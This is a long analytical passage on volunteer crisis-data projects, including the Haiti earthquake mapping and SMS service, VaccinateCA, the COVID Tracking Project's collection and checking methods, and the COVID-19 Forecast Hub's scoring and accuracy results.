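By 24 January aid workers were printing the Haiti map and loading it onto handheld GPS units, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Map volunteers help Haiti Search & Rescue* (2010). The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *WikiProject Haiti/Earthquake map resources* records that the World Bank printed a giant poster for its situation room and that volunteers sent drives of map data to the Haitian government. Paper, drives and maps stored on phones suited people who could not rely on an internet connection.

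Mission 4636 nearly closed for lack of users. For the first three days its messages went to two staff of the non-profit InSTEDD, who passed them by hand to search-and-rescue teams at the airport. Then they left Haiti, and other relief organisations showed little interest. At the start of the second week the organisers were close to shutting the service down. A little over two days later they learned that the US Coast Guard was still using the messages and wanted more of them.

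The organisers declined an offer from Haiti's main telephone network to advertise the number on every customer's phone, because they did not want to attract more messages than they could handle. At its peak the service could process about 10,000 messages a day, roughly one for every thousand Haitians. The organisers also feared that people might wait for help that was not coming instead of looking for it elsewhere.

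VaccinateCA's own website drew tens of thousands of visitors a day at its peak, but the group expected to reach far more people through Google. One of the group's coordinators worked at Google and tracked down the team responsible for vaccine searches. Google began showing the group's listings on 2 March, nearly seven weeks after the launch. Google told the volunteers that they had raised the number of California sites it could list from 127 to about 5,000. By late May the group was tracking more than 75,000 locations across the United States.

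The whole effort cost about $1.2 million, split about evenly between salaries and call centres. My Turn cost more than $50 million in 2021, but the two figures are not directly comparable because My Turn also had to handle appointments. McKenzie calculated that, at about 100 calls per agent per day, it would take 60 agents to call every pharmacy in California daily, or 20 to call each one every three days. Either would be a small contract by call-centre industry standards.

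The effect on health is much harder to establish. In the Complex Systems episode *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, McKenzie estimated that the work probably saved a few thousand lives. His rule of thumb is that giving 10,000 doses one day earlier saves one life, so saving a few thousand would take tens of millions of days of waiting removed across all doses. He believes the Google listings alone account for many millions of those days. But a listing saves time only if the dose would otherwise have sat in a freezer. If another patient would have taken it that same afternoon, the listing only changes who gets it.

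The volunteers found one clear case of doses sitting unused. A caller noticed that the county booking website in San Bernardino did not list Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain with 13 branches there, and none of them had received any appointments. The pharmacist rang the county, which fixed the omission within about half an hour. The group estimates that this released more than 500 doses. McKenzie had hoped to find many errors like this, but writes that they did not turn up in large numbers.

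Supply improved and donors moved on to other causes, so the group let its staff go at the end of June and closed its data feeds in early August.

### Who did the useful work in Haiti

Many early accounts credited the success of Mission 4636 to Ushahidi and a group of students in Boston, mostly from Tufts University, who used Ushahidi's software to run a public crisis map. Trajectory Magazine, for example, credits the students' leader, Patrick Meier, and his group with setting up the text-message line. Robert Munro, who ran the volunteers' translation platform, later analysed the records and reached a very different conclusion.

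The service processed about 80,000 messages and sent responders about 45,000 relevant, unique reports. The students in Boston processed and mapped about 3,000 of the messages, or 4 percent. Fred Michel, a Haitian graphic designer in Montreal, processed more than 4,000. Munro weighted tasks by how long they took, so that a translation, for example, counted as slightly more work than finding a location. By this measure, about 95 percent of the workforce was Haitian. Most were volunteers living abroad, and paid workers in Mirebalais, Haiti, handled about a quarter of all reports.

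The Creole speakers were also much faster, typically translating, categorising and locating a message in under five minutes. The students typically took more than four hours to locate a message that somebody else had already translated. Many messages used slang names or mentioned places that no map labelled, and a person who had grown up nearby could click on the right spot. The two groups were about equally accurate. The best locations came from the students refining what the Creole speakers had marked, so outsiders were more useful for checking the Creole speakers' work than for replacing them.

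Munro also doubts that the public map led to many rescues or deliveries. In one case, a clinic's need for diesel appeared on the map and fuel arrived, but the request had reached American officials by email and telephone through an emergency manager. He thinks people mostly used the map as a convenient place to store information that was already moving through other channels. He also objected that the map published the text of messages, including names, which his own group had refused to do.

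Heinzelman and Waters, two members of the Boston project, gave their account in *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), written for the United States Institute of Peace. They report that responders soon began using the map to decide how, when and where to send resources. Their greatest difficulty was verifying and prioritising the many reports, for which they found makeshift but adequate solutions. Responders evidently valued the group. It received a request for help with coordinates from an American aircraft carrier off the coast, and the Marine Corps thanked it after saving two people. Munro replies that two Haitians living abroad had processed the messages behind that rescue.

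Both sides had a stake, but Munro's figures on volume and speed come from the system's own records and seem more reliable than recollections. His case about the map's effect is weaker, because it is hard to show that nobody acted on information from a public web page. Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011), in *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, set out to assess how effective and relevant the map was in its first two weeks. By Munro's account, they found no evidence that it contributed to the responses to text messages. But they had to cancel their trip to Haiti and never spoke to the people who had sent the messages.

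Nobody seems to have published a count of how many messages led to action. The US military credited the service with saving hundreds of lives and helping to bring the first aid to thousands of people, but its records were classified at the time. According to Munro, the most common response was to deliver supplies outside the capital, and few messages were about people trapped in rubble.

### Comparing launch speeds

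In the table, "first proven use" means the earliest documented case of someone outside the group benefiting from or working with the product. The last row covers a later deployment of Sahana, after an earthquake in Sichuan, China.

| Effort | Starting point | First output | First proven use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahana, Sri Lanka | Volunteers start writing it, days after the tsunami | 2 to 4 weeks | No exact date; the government's relief centre used it |
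| OpenStreetMap, Haiti | Earthquake, 12 January 2010 | Hours | By day 12, when aid workers were carrying the maps |
| Mission 4636 | Idea for the service | 48 hours | Within about 5 days: one rescue that InSTEDD's staff knew of |
| VaccinateCA | Volunteers start work, 13 January 2021 | 1 day | Day 6, when a volunteer's listing led to vaccinations |
| Sahana, Chengdu | City government's approval, 21 May 2008 | 4 days | By day 22, when it had helped to reunite 42 families |

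These times are measured from different starting points, which makes some efforts look faster than they were. VaccinateCA took only a day, but American regulators had authorised the first vaccine more than a month earlier, so most of the delay came before anybody started work.

Existing tools saved the most time. VaccinateCA ran on Discord, a chat program, and Airtable, an online spreadsheet and database. The group began replacing Airtable with custom software only after the launch, according to Willison's *VaccinateCA internal blog*. Mission 4636 used technology that was years old because its organisers thought it irresponsible to rely on unproven tools when lives were at stake.

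Sahana shows the difference most clearly, because volunteers first launched it without existing software and later with it. After the tsunami, a paid team of five developers took over the core of the program and began overhauling it. By 2007 the governments of Sri Lanka, Pakistan, the Philippines and Indonesia had officially deployed it, according to LIRNEasia's *Sahana wins software award given last year to Wikipedia* (2007). When the Sichuan earthquake struck in May 2008, the main job was to translate the program into Chinese and adapt it. New York City later used Sahana during Hurricane Sandy, LIRNEasia reports.

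*A Global Collaboration to Deploy Help to China* describes how American students prepared one module for translation by going through all 6,400 lines of its code, first in a hotel room and then in a car on the way home. Officials in Chengdu, the provincial capital, eventually chose other modules, so the students' work went unused there. Starting before the city agreed wasted some of the volunteers' effort, but it helped them get the system running four days after the agreement.

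It also helped when the inputs were public, since anyone could trace the satellite images or phone a pharmacist. Mission 4636 needed a private input, a free number on Haiti's largest telephone network, and got it quickly only because one of the organisers had the right contact. Waiting for permission can delay even trivial things. IBM donated 15 laptops for collecting data in Sri Lanka, but the volunteers had to wait while Microsoft first refused and then granted free Windows licences.

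A founder who is free to decide can skip much of this waiting. McKenzie put $20,000 of his own savings on a prepaid card for the group to spend. His volunteers also felt free to act on their own. He told them to wait two weeks before translating the website because he expected it to take too long, but some of them ignored him and had a working version the next morning. But the same freedom let the Boston group publish Haitians' messages over the objections of the people who had translated them, with no superior able to stop it.

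## Keeping a volunteer dataset accurate

The COVID Tracking Project could tolerate fewer gaps and errors than VaccinateCA because readers added up its totals and compared them with the previous day's. It published these totals every day from 7 March 2020 to 7 March 2021 for 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. If the definition of a figure changed from one day to the next, the resulting jump could look like an outbreak.

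The COVID Tracking Project started with a dozen or so volunteers (The COVID Tracking Project, *Tech partners*). Within weeks it had several hundred, including students, technology workers, doctors and journalists (99% Invisible podcast). By August it had 300 to 350 active volunteers, with about a dozen on each data-entry shift (Tableau, 2020). Over the whole year, more than 800 people took part as volunteers or staff (UCSF Library, *The COVID Tracking Project Archive*). Foundations paid for the work, The Atlantic gave administrative support, and paid contractors managed operations (Duryee and Miller).

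On any given day, most of the active volunteers were doing work other than data entry, such as reviewing data quality, building the website and its databases, writing to state officials or looking after other volunteers.

### One afternoon's shift

Volunteers collected the figures every afternoon in a session of about three hours, which a shift lead ran on Slack, a workplace chat program. A journalism student who felt unprepared despite the training watched a shift the day before joining one, and found the lead asking light-hearted questions and the regulars joking with one another, according to NYU Journalism's *Sam's Covid Tracking Project Reflection*.

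Each volunteer opened a state health department's website, found the latest running totals for tests, cases, hospital patients and deaths, and entered them in a shared spreadsheet. Volunteers took other figures from PDFs and livestreamed press conferences. Missouri's dashboard did not display the total number of specimens tested, so the project retrieved that figure from the underlying data with an automatic query.

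A second person then checked the entries. When a source was ambiguous, the shift lead decided how to record it, and volunteers wrote public notes about anything odd. Data entry finished at 5:30 p.m. Eastern time, and the project published the new figures by about 7 p.m. If a state updated its website later in the evening, the project recorded the change the next day.

From 14 March 2020 the project also kept timestamped screenshots of its sources. States regularly overwrote the previous day's numbers, so without a screenshot nobody could later prove what a page had displayed.

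One Mississippi record shows how the screenshots helped. On 19 May 2020 volunteers recorded 11,704 cases for the state. By 10 June the project had also entered that number in a separate column for confirmed cases, meaning those with a positive laboratory test. In September it deleted the second entry because screenshots showed that Mississippi had begun separating confirmed from probable cases only around 1 June, so the earlier number might have included both. The volunteers had copied the figure correctly in May, and the correction changed only how it was classified. The COVID Tracking Project's *Published data* (2020) lists seven versions of this record.

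### Why people did the copying

The COVID Tracking Project relied primarily on people to collect these numbers, although scrapers, which are programs that read websites automatically, could have collected many of them. It used scrapers for some jobs. The project explained in its FAQ that 56 jurisdictions supplied dozens of figures in many different ways and continually changed their systems and definitions. It asked programmers who wanted to improve its tools to learn manual collection first.

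Scrapers break when a website changes, sometimes without anyone noticing. If a county reports irregularly, a missing update looks much like a day with nothing new to report. Miller, Charepoo and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of COVID-19 data*, concluded that scraping was not yet quicker or more accurate than manual entry. They drew on their experience running BroadStreet, a rival dataset that about 120 volunteers compiled by hand, so they had some stake in the answer.

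The stronger argument for manual entry is that a person reads the text around the number. If a state adds a footnote explaining that its total now includes a new kind of test, a working scraper will keep copying the total, but a volunteer might notice the footnote and ask about it.

Manual entry took a lot of labor, though. A dozen people working three hours a day for a year comes to about 13,000 hours, not counting anyone who built tools or wrote to states. It was also slow, and the project accepted that its count would often be behind the automated trackers. The project did not have enough people to collect county figures by hand, so it left those to Johns Hopkins University, The New York Times and USAFacts, a non-profit that compiles government data.

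### What a second check can catch

Suppose volunteers copy 1,000 figures a day and get 2 percent of them wrong by mistyping a digit or reading the wrong column. That makes 20 errors. A checker who catches 90 percent of them finds 18 and misses two, so the error rate falls to 0.2 percent. A second checker who is just as good, and whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, brings it down to 0.02 percent, or one wrong figure every five days. In general, if *e* is the share of entries that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that a checker catches and *n* the number of checks, then:

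remaining error = *e* × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

Now suppose a state's website reads "total tests: 500,000", and that these are swabs from 400,000 people. A volunteer enters 500,000 in the column for people tested. The checker opens the same website, sees the same number and approves it. For this kind of mistake *c* is zero, so the error survives any number of checks. If half a percent of the figures have a misread definition, in addition to the 2 percent with copying errors, the rates look like this:

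| Checks | Copying errors | Misread definitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| One | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Two | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.52% |
| Three | 0.002% | 0.5% | 0.502% |

The first check is well worth doing, but a third is almost useless, so the project would do better to have the third checker read state documentation instead.

Misread definitions also tend to do more damage than typing errors, because they push the figures in the same direction every day and the graph still looks smooth and believable. A mistyped digit usually affects one day and often produces a visible jump. In the example, if 40,000 people had tested positive, the share of people testing positive would appear to be 8 percent when it was 10.

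The project had this trouble with its national count of tests. Some states counted people, some counted specimens, and some counted "test encounters", meaning the number of people tested each day, added up over time. A woman who is tested once a week for four weeks, with two swabs each time, counts as one person, four encounters and eight specimens. Many states did not make clear which they were counting.

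With no federal standard, the project used whatever testing figures it could get. For most states it added positive results to negative ones, which usually gave the number of people tested. By August 2020, enough states had clarified their definitions that the project started to prefer counts of encounters and specimens. On 17 September it applied the change to the national total for four states (Colorado, Massachusetts, North Dakota and Rhode Island). This added 2,136,206 tests, spread back over the months since March, which were largely repeat tests that the old method had left out.

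When some states stopped publishing negative results, the project calculated them by subtracting cases from total tests. But cases are counted in people, and the test totals sometimes counted specimens or encounters, so subtracting one from the other didn't always give a valid count. In January 2021 the project began deleting these values, starting with ten states and the District of Columbia.

The project had documented its mixed units, so these were more compromises than blunders, but a reader who downloaded the numbers and skipped the notes would still have been misled. Madrigal told Washington Monthly that people think of data as a raw good, when it is really manufactured.

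### Grading the states

The project copied each state's figures but had no control over what the state published. Its volunteers contacted officials to press for better reporting, and the project gave each state a public grade.

The first grades covered only the most basic categories of data. On 23 April 2020 the project launched a more demanding system, described in The COVID Tracking Project's *State grades*. The new system graded states on 16 factors in five groups, including whether a state published its total tests, its number of patients in intensive care, and its cases and deaths by race. A state could earn extra credit for publishing machine-readable data.

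These grades measured how complete a state's reporting was, not how accurate it was, but that was easy to miss. North Carolina's health department advertised on its website that the project had rated its data quality A+. The John Locke Foundation's *Interpret North Carolina's historic COVID data with caution* (2021) objected that the state's figures changed often and sometimes radically. The foundation is a conservative think tank and was attacking a Democratic governor's administration, but its complaint was fair, because a state could publish all 16 items and get several of them wrong.

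The project came to agree that a single letter grade was a poor summary of a state's reporting, so it dropped the grades and instead described whether particular aspects of the reporting had few, some or serious problems.

State reporting improved during 2020, by at least one outside measure. Resolve to Save Lives' *Despite Improvement, Most Essential COVID-19 Data Still Not Available for U.S. States* found that the share of essential data points available to the public had risen from 40 percent in July to 54 percent. How much the grades contributed is unclear, since reporters and researchers were requesting the same information and the pandemic itself put pressure on states to publish it.

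### Comparing the count with the CDC's

A dataset's reviewers all look at the same sources, so comparing it with someone else's count can expose errors they miss. The project could first make this comparison in May 2020, when the CDC began publishing state-by-state testing figures. Defense One's *The State and Federal Data on COVID-19 Testing Don't Match Up* (2020) describes the findings of an initial analysis.

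The national totals matched, and so did cases and deaths. But in 22 states the CDC's test count differed from the state's own by more than 10 percent, and in 13 of those by more than 25 percent. Florida reported about 700,000 tests, while the CDC reported more than 919,000. In New Hampshire, the CDC reported about half as many tests as the state did.

Because the discrepancies went in both directions, they roughly cancelled out in the national total. The matching totals are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than they first appear. They would have reassured someone who wanted to know how much testing the country was doing, but they were no help to a governor comparing two states.

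The CDC counted every test while some states counted people, but the analysis concluded that this explained only part of the gap. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, suggested that the CDC might also be including antibody tests in some states. Viral tests detect current infections and antibody tests detect signs of past ones, so combining them gives a poor picture of where the virus is spreading.

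Rivers appears to have been right. As late as 18 May, the CDC stated on its website that its figures covered only viral tests. Within days it replaced that statement with wording that strongly implied the count included both kinds. Route Fifty's *'How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?'* (2020) reported that the number of tests rose from 10.2 million to 10.8 million and the share coming back positive fell by about a percentage point. The project meanwhile set out its own comparison in the 55-page *Assessment of the CDC's New COVID-19 Data Reporting* (2020).

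The CDC had far more expertise and legal authority than the volunteers, but it still mixed two kinds of test. Entering its numbers a second time would not have revealed the problem.

### Agreement among five datasets

Miller and colleagues made a broader comparison of daily new cases and deaths from 15 March to 30 June 2020 in five datasets: the COVID Tracking Project, Johns Hopkins, The New York Times, USAFacts and their own BroadStreet. For each pair of datasets, they calculated a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They counted values above 0.75 as excellent and 0.60 to 0.75 as good.

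The table gives each dataset's average agreement with the other four on national figures.

| Dataset | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| The New York Times | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| USAFacts | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| COVID Tracking Project | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| BroadStreet | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The volunteers' case count agreed with the other counts about as well as those of a university, a newspaper and an established non-profit did. For deaths, all the counts agreed less, and the volunteers' count agreed slightly less than the rest.

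Agreement was much worse within some states. For deaths in New York, average agreement was 0.20, and the share of known cases that had died by 30 June ranged from 6.3 to 8.2 percent across the five datasets. In Colorado, the COVID Tracking Project's agreement with the others on deaths was 0.09. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the project used figures only from state-level authorities, while the other four also used county figures at least some of the time.

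Much of the disagreement was about dates. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two datasets both recorded 294 new cases over the same nine days. One spread them fairly evenly, at between 19 and 48 a day. The other had 167 on a single day, none on several days and minus 59 on another, evidently because somebody had corrected an earlier total. Anyone reading the second dataset day by day would have seen a misleading spike. Miller and colleagues recommended using moving averages, and the COVID Tracking Project likewise advised averaging its figures over seven or 14 days.

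The study's kappa values probably make the data look more accurate than they were. Miller and colleagues dropped negative counts and smoothed the rest over three days before comparing them. They acknowledge that the unsmoothed data were extremely unreliable. More importantly, kappa measures agreement, and five datasets can contain the same wrong number if they all take it from the same health department. The study also left out test counts, which were the project's original purpose.

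The authors had a conflict of interest, but their own dataset, BroadStreet, came last, so there is little reason to suspect them of tilting the result in its favour. They point out that BroadStreet revised old figures to reflect when people fell ill or died, which would lower its agreement with the other datasets even if it made the data better. But BroadStreet's reviewers also routinely compared their totals with the other four datasets and investigated large differences, which should have raised agreement. The study can't separate these effects.

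### Late, missing and incompatible reports

Even perfect copying would have left many problems in the data. Testing and reporting slowed at weekends, and officials caught up early the next week. Some states reported certain figures only once a week. Laboratories and counties sometimes released a large backlog on one day. In August 2020 California disclosed that its computer system had been missing some of the results laboratories sent in, and officials did not know how many.

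Washington State reported no daily tests from 1 August 2020 because of problems with its disease-reporting system. COVID Exit Strategy, a website that relied on the project's data, then wrongly showed 100 percent of the state's tests coming back positive, because its calculation had no new tests to divide by. The site's *Daily log* (2020) explained the error to readers.

Some states published figures that nobody could combine. One might group patients aged 25 to 35 while another used 30 to 45, so the project never produced a national count by age. New York City reported thousands of probable COVID-19 deaths that New York State left out of its total. The project's rule was to use state sources, so it left these deaths out too, and its death count was lower than some others.

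Adding up incomplete reports could produce impossible results. More states reported how many patients were currently in intensive care than how many had been admitted to it in total, so the national count of current intensive care patients was sometimes higher than the count of all such patients to date.

When a figure had a problem, the project usually added a note explaining it. If a note was not enough, the project stopped publishing the figure. In November 2020 it removed from its website the national totals for people who had recovered or had ever been hospitalised or in intensive care. Two months later it also dropped the recovery figures for individual states, after a review found that no two states defined "recovered" the same way. Some counted anyone who had not died within a certain time as recovered, including people with lasting disabilities. The project also declined to calculate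 the share of tests that were positive, which many people wanted, because the states' units were too inconsistent.

Withdrawing a number was probably one of the project's better habits, even if it can look like failure. ProPublica's *How many people in the US are hospitalized with COVID-19* reported that in July 2020 the project told readers its hospitalisation figures were, for now, unreliable and likely too low. The federal government had just changed how hospitals reported their data, and the project did not trust the new federal figures on their own either.

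### Who relied on the count

In early May 2020, the CDC was reporting about half a million tests nationwide, while the project had found more than 7.5 million. The White House had already used the volunteers' figures in a late-April report on national testing strategy.

By its own count, the COVID Tracking Project was cited in over 7,700 news stories and more than 1,000 academic papers. Two presidential administrations and the CDC used its data, researchers built forecasts on it, and federal lawmakers drew on it in at least 11 letters demanding answers about the pandemic response. This wide use shows how badly people needed the data, but it isn't evidence that the data was accurate.

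The project had published its data in a public Google spreadsheet since March, and people connected their own programs to it in ways the volunteers had never intended. This made the layout harder to change, because each change broke some of those programs and their owners asked for help. The project froze the spreadsheet in November 2020 and took it offline on 24 December, directing users to downloadable files and a supported data feed.

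### The strain on volunteers and the decision to close

The count of COVID cases and deaths had to come out every day, and some of the deaths that volunteers entered were those of people they loved. One student, who took a semester off from university to work on the project and related research, wrote "I felt every case and death" in Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Podcast reveals early days of COVID tracking* (2023).

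Erin Kissane, who joined soon after the launch and became managing editor, said in late March 2020 that "we hope the CDC will put us out of business", according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone. Can we see clearly now?* In February 2021, Kissane and Madrigal wrote that they had planned to work for a couple of weeks at most, but every few months they asked whether they could stop and judged the federal data still too patchy.

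By early 2021 the volunteers thought federal data had improved enough for them to stop. Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* (2021) reports that they pointed to the CDC's vaccine tracker and its county-level testing data. They also had a much better basis for stopping than an agency's promise, because they had been checking federal hospital figures against their own and displaying the two side by side since December. The numbers were very similar after allowing for differences in definitions and timing.

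The last daily update, on 7 March 2021, recorded 1.2 million tests, 41,265 new cases, 40,212 people in hospital and 839 deaths. Johns Hopkins took over compiling the testing data from public sources, as Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021) reported.

The volunteers stopped shortly before the last states joined the federal system. The CDC had started a programme in April 2020 to collect detailed electronic test results from every state, and connecting them all took just over a year, according to Route Fifty's *America's Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021).

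Some of the team stayed on through the summer to correct old figures and write up what they had learned. They published a final version of the dataset in July 2021. The following year The Atlantic donated the project's records, including the screenshots, to the University of California, San Francisco, so researchers can still check the volunteers' numbers against what the states displayed at the time.

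## Using forecasts and models from outsiders

A reviewer can check yesterday's COVID count in a minute on the state's website, but can't check a forecast of next month's deaths against the actual figure until that figure exists. By then, a hospital may have hired staff or a university may have reopened based on the forecast.

Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021) describes how a team led by two University of Illinois physicists, Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, modelled how students would study, eat and party, and even how many virus particles someone gives off when yelling in a crowded bar. The university followed the model's guidance and reopened with masks, contact tracing and two tests a week for every student. A week into the autumn term of 2020, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by late November.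 The team had not expected some infected students to ignore quarantine and go to parties, a mistake that even a line-by-line review of the code could have missed.

Goldenfeld replied that the model was meant to show whether the measures could work, not to predict case numbers. That is a reasonable use of a model, but administrators deciding whether to reopen also needed to know how likely the plan was to fail.

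Forecasts of epidemics can also change what they predict. People who read that a wave of infections is coming may stay at home and make the wave smaller, whereas evacuating a city does not change a hurricane's path. Modellers therefore distinguish forecasts from scenario projections. A forecast predicts what will happen, so anyone can later check it against the outcome. A scenario projection describes what would happen under stated conditions, such as a state closing its schools. If the state keeps them open, there is no outcome to compare the projection with.

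### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In early April 2020 the CDC and Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts. Universities, government laboratories, companies and unaffiliated individuals took part. By May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

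The organisers accepted any team that used the required format and supplied a licence and a short description of its methods. They did not vet the modellers or collect their code. Each prediction had to specify a place, a quantity and a date, such as the number of deaths California would report in a particular week. Teams could give up to 23 quantiles for each prediction. A quantile is a value with a stated chance that the outcome will fall below it, so a team that sets its 10 percent quantile at 900 deaths thinks there is a one in ten chance of fewer than 900. The range between the 10 and 90 percent quantiles is an 80 percent interval.

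For the first month, the hub's staff converted teams' published forecasts into this format. From May 2020 they required teams to do it, and software checked the files. Teams had until Monday evening each week to submit, and the hub time-stamped every file so that nobody could secretly revise a forecast after seeing the result. The organisers announced in advance that they would score death forecasts against Johns Hopkins University's count. A team with several versions of a model had to choose beforehand which one would count, so that it couldn't pick the best one afterwards.

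The hub added two models of its own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline predicts that each coming week will have as many deaths as the most recent one, with a range based on how much weekly deaths have varied in the past. A model that can't beat the baseline is of little use as a forecast. The ensemble combines the forecasts from all eligible teams, and the CDC published the result every week.

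At first the ensemble used the mean of the teams' values at each quantile, but from late July 2020 it used the median. If five teams predict 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,780 and the median is 1,000. One broken model therefore has little effect on the median, which matters when anyone may submit a forecast.

This arrangement largely avoids the review bottleneck, because a program can score a thousand forecasts about as easily as one. But it needs frequent outcomes. The hub had new death counts from every state each week, whereas forecasting teams that watch for AI emergencies have far fewer outcomes to learn from.

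### Scoring an interval

A narrow interval is more useful than a wide one if it turns out to be right, but it is also more likely to be wrong. The interval score accounts for both:

interval score = width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval

Here α is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside the interval. For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, and the score rises by ten points for each death by which the outcome misses the interval. A lower score is better. If the interval is 900 to 1,100 and the outcome is 1,200, the score is 200 + 10 × 100 = 1,200. A wider interval of 700 to 1,300 contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 600.

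| 80 percent interval | Score if 1,000 die | Score if 1,140 die | Score if 1,200 die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 700 to 1,300 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Raising the top of an 80 percent interval by one death always adds one point to the score, and it removes ten if the outcome lies above the interval. A forecaster therefore benefits from raising the top as long as they believe the chance of an outcome above it is more than one in ten. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best expected score comes from leaving a 10 percent chance on each side, as an 80 percent interval is supposed to. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Counting how often intervals contain the outcome isn't proper, because a forecaster could win by always giving a very wide interval, such as zero to a million.

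The hub's main measure, the weighted interval score, combines *K* = 11 intervals, from 10 percent to 98 percent, with the median forecast *m*. If *y* is the outcome, then:

weighted interval score = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2) × interval score] / (*K* + ½)

Multiplying by α/2 makes each death outside an interval count equally, whichever interval it is. If a forecaster is so sure that all the intervals shrink to a single number, the formula gives the distance between that number and the outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that the logarithmic score, which earlier forecasting challenges used, was unsuitable because it needs a complete probability distribution and the hub collected only quantiles.

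### How accurate the forecasts were

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The models included an ensemble and a baseline that assumed nothing would change. Eighteen models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline, and the other nine did not.

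The ensemble had the lowest error, 39 percent below the baseline's. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was rarely far off. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. Its 95 percent intervals contained the outcome 90 percent of the time. Most individual models' intervals contained it less often, and for three models the figure was below 35 percent.

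Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams predicted deaths 20 weeks ahead in every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. However, the baseline also became less accurate at longer ranges. Only 11 models beat it at one week, while 19 did at four weeks, so modelling was more useful for the longer-range forecasts.

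The models were least accurate when the trend changed, which is a problem for hospitals because they most need a warning just before a wave. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. Combining forecasts can cancel out errors that differ between models, but not an error that most of them share. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time.

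Cases were harder to predict than deaths. In September 2021 the hub limited its main ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead, and that December the CDC stopped publicising case forecasts because they were unreliable.

### Youyang Gu's one-person model

Youyang Gu was a 26-year-old data scientist who had written trading algorithms and had no training in epidemiology. In spring 2020 he noticed that two famous models gave very different death tolls. Imperial College London had warned of about two million American deaths if nobody did anything to slow the virus, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle predicted about 60,000 by August. The actual toll at the start of August was about 160,000. NDTV's *The 27-Year-Old MIT Grad Who Became A Covid Data Superstar* (2021) recounts how Gu built his own model in a week at his parents' home.

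Gu's model simulated people moving through four stages: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Epidemiologists had used this method for decades. Gu added machine learning to choose the simulation's settings, such as how fast the virus spread, by comparing the simulation's output with past deaths. He left out tests and hospital admissions because states reported them inconsistently. Capocci reports in *Youyang Gu* that Gu took his data from the COVID Tracking Project and could produce all his projections on a laptop in under half an hour.

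In late April, Gu predicted 80,000 deaths by 9 May, and the count that day was 79,926. At about the same time, IHME predicted that the country would not pass 80,000 deaths in all of 2020. The CDC soon added Gu's forecasts to its website. His final forecast, from 5 October, was 231,000 deaths by 1 November, with a range of 221,000 to 245,000. The reported number was 230,995, according to *Past Updates*, a log on Gu's website.

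Gu's range was wide, so getting within five deaths was luck. He was also forecasting a running total, and roughly 210,000 people had already died when he made the forecast. Reich's scoring is better evidence of skill. Reich told Bloomberg Businessweek, in the profile that NDTV republished, that Gu's model was "consistently among the top".

Gu stopped forecasting deaths that autumn because other models had become good enough. Christopher Murray, IHME's director, was more critical, saying that Gu's model missed the virus's seasonal pattern and predicted that the epidemic would fade in the winter, when a huge wave arrived instead. Murray was defending a rival model, but he was right that the method has limits. A model that learns from past deaths can be accurate a few weeks ahead and still be unable to predict the effects of a new variant or vaccine.

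### Did outsiders beat the epidemiologists?

The hub's records do not support the general claim that clever outsiders forecast better than epidemiologists, an idea that Gu's success encouraged. In this selection from Cramer and colleagues' results, outsiders and specialists both appear among the most and least accurate forecasters. An error of 1.00 equals the baseline's, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | Relative error | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
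|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Dean Karlen, physicist | 0.64 | 86% |
| Steve McConnell, of a software company | 0.74 | 80% |
| Robert Pagano, unaffiliated | 0.77 | 72% |
| Northeastern University epidemic modellers | 0.77 | 71% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Johns Hopkins infectious-disease group | 0.99 | 82% |
| Robert Walraven, unaffiliated | 1.13 | 51% |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 3.17 | 87% |

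Gu is missing from the comparison because Cramer and colleagues included only models with eligible forecasts for at least 47 of the 79 weeks, and he stopped too early. The rule makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes everyone else who stopped too early, including any outsiders who quit because their forecasts were bad.

Journalists usually hear about amateur forecasters after they have succeeded. Suppose 50 equally skilled outsiders each have an even chance of beating the official forecast in any given month. After five months, one or two of them will probably have beaten it every time by luck, and they will seem unusually skilled. Luck is unlikely to explain Gu's record, because he published his forecasts beforehand and they covered every state, week after week. But his record is that of one unusually able person, so it is weak evidence of how well the next volunteer will do.

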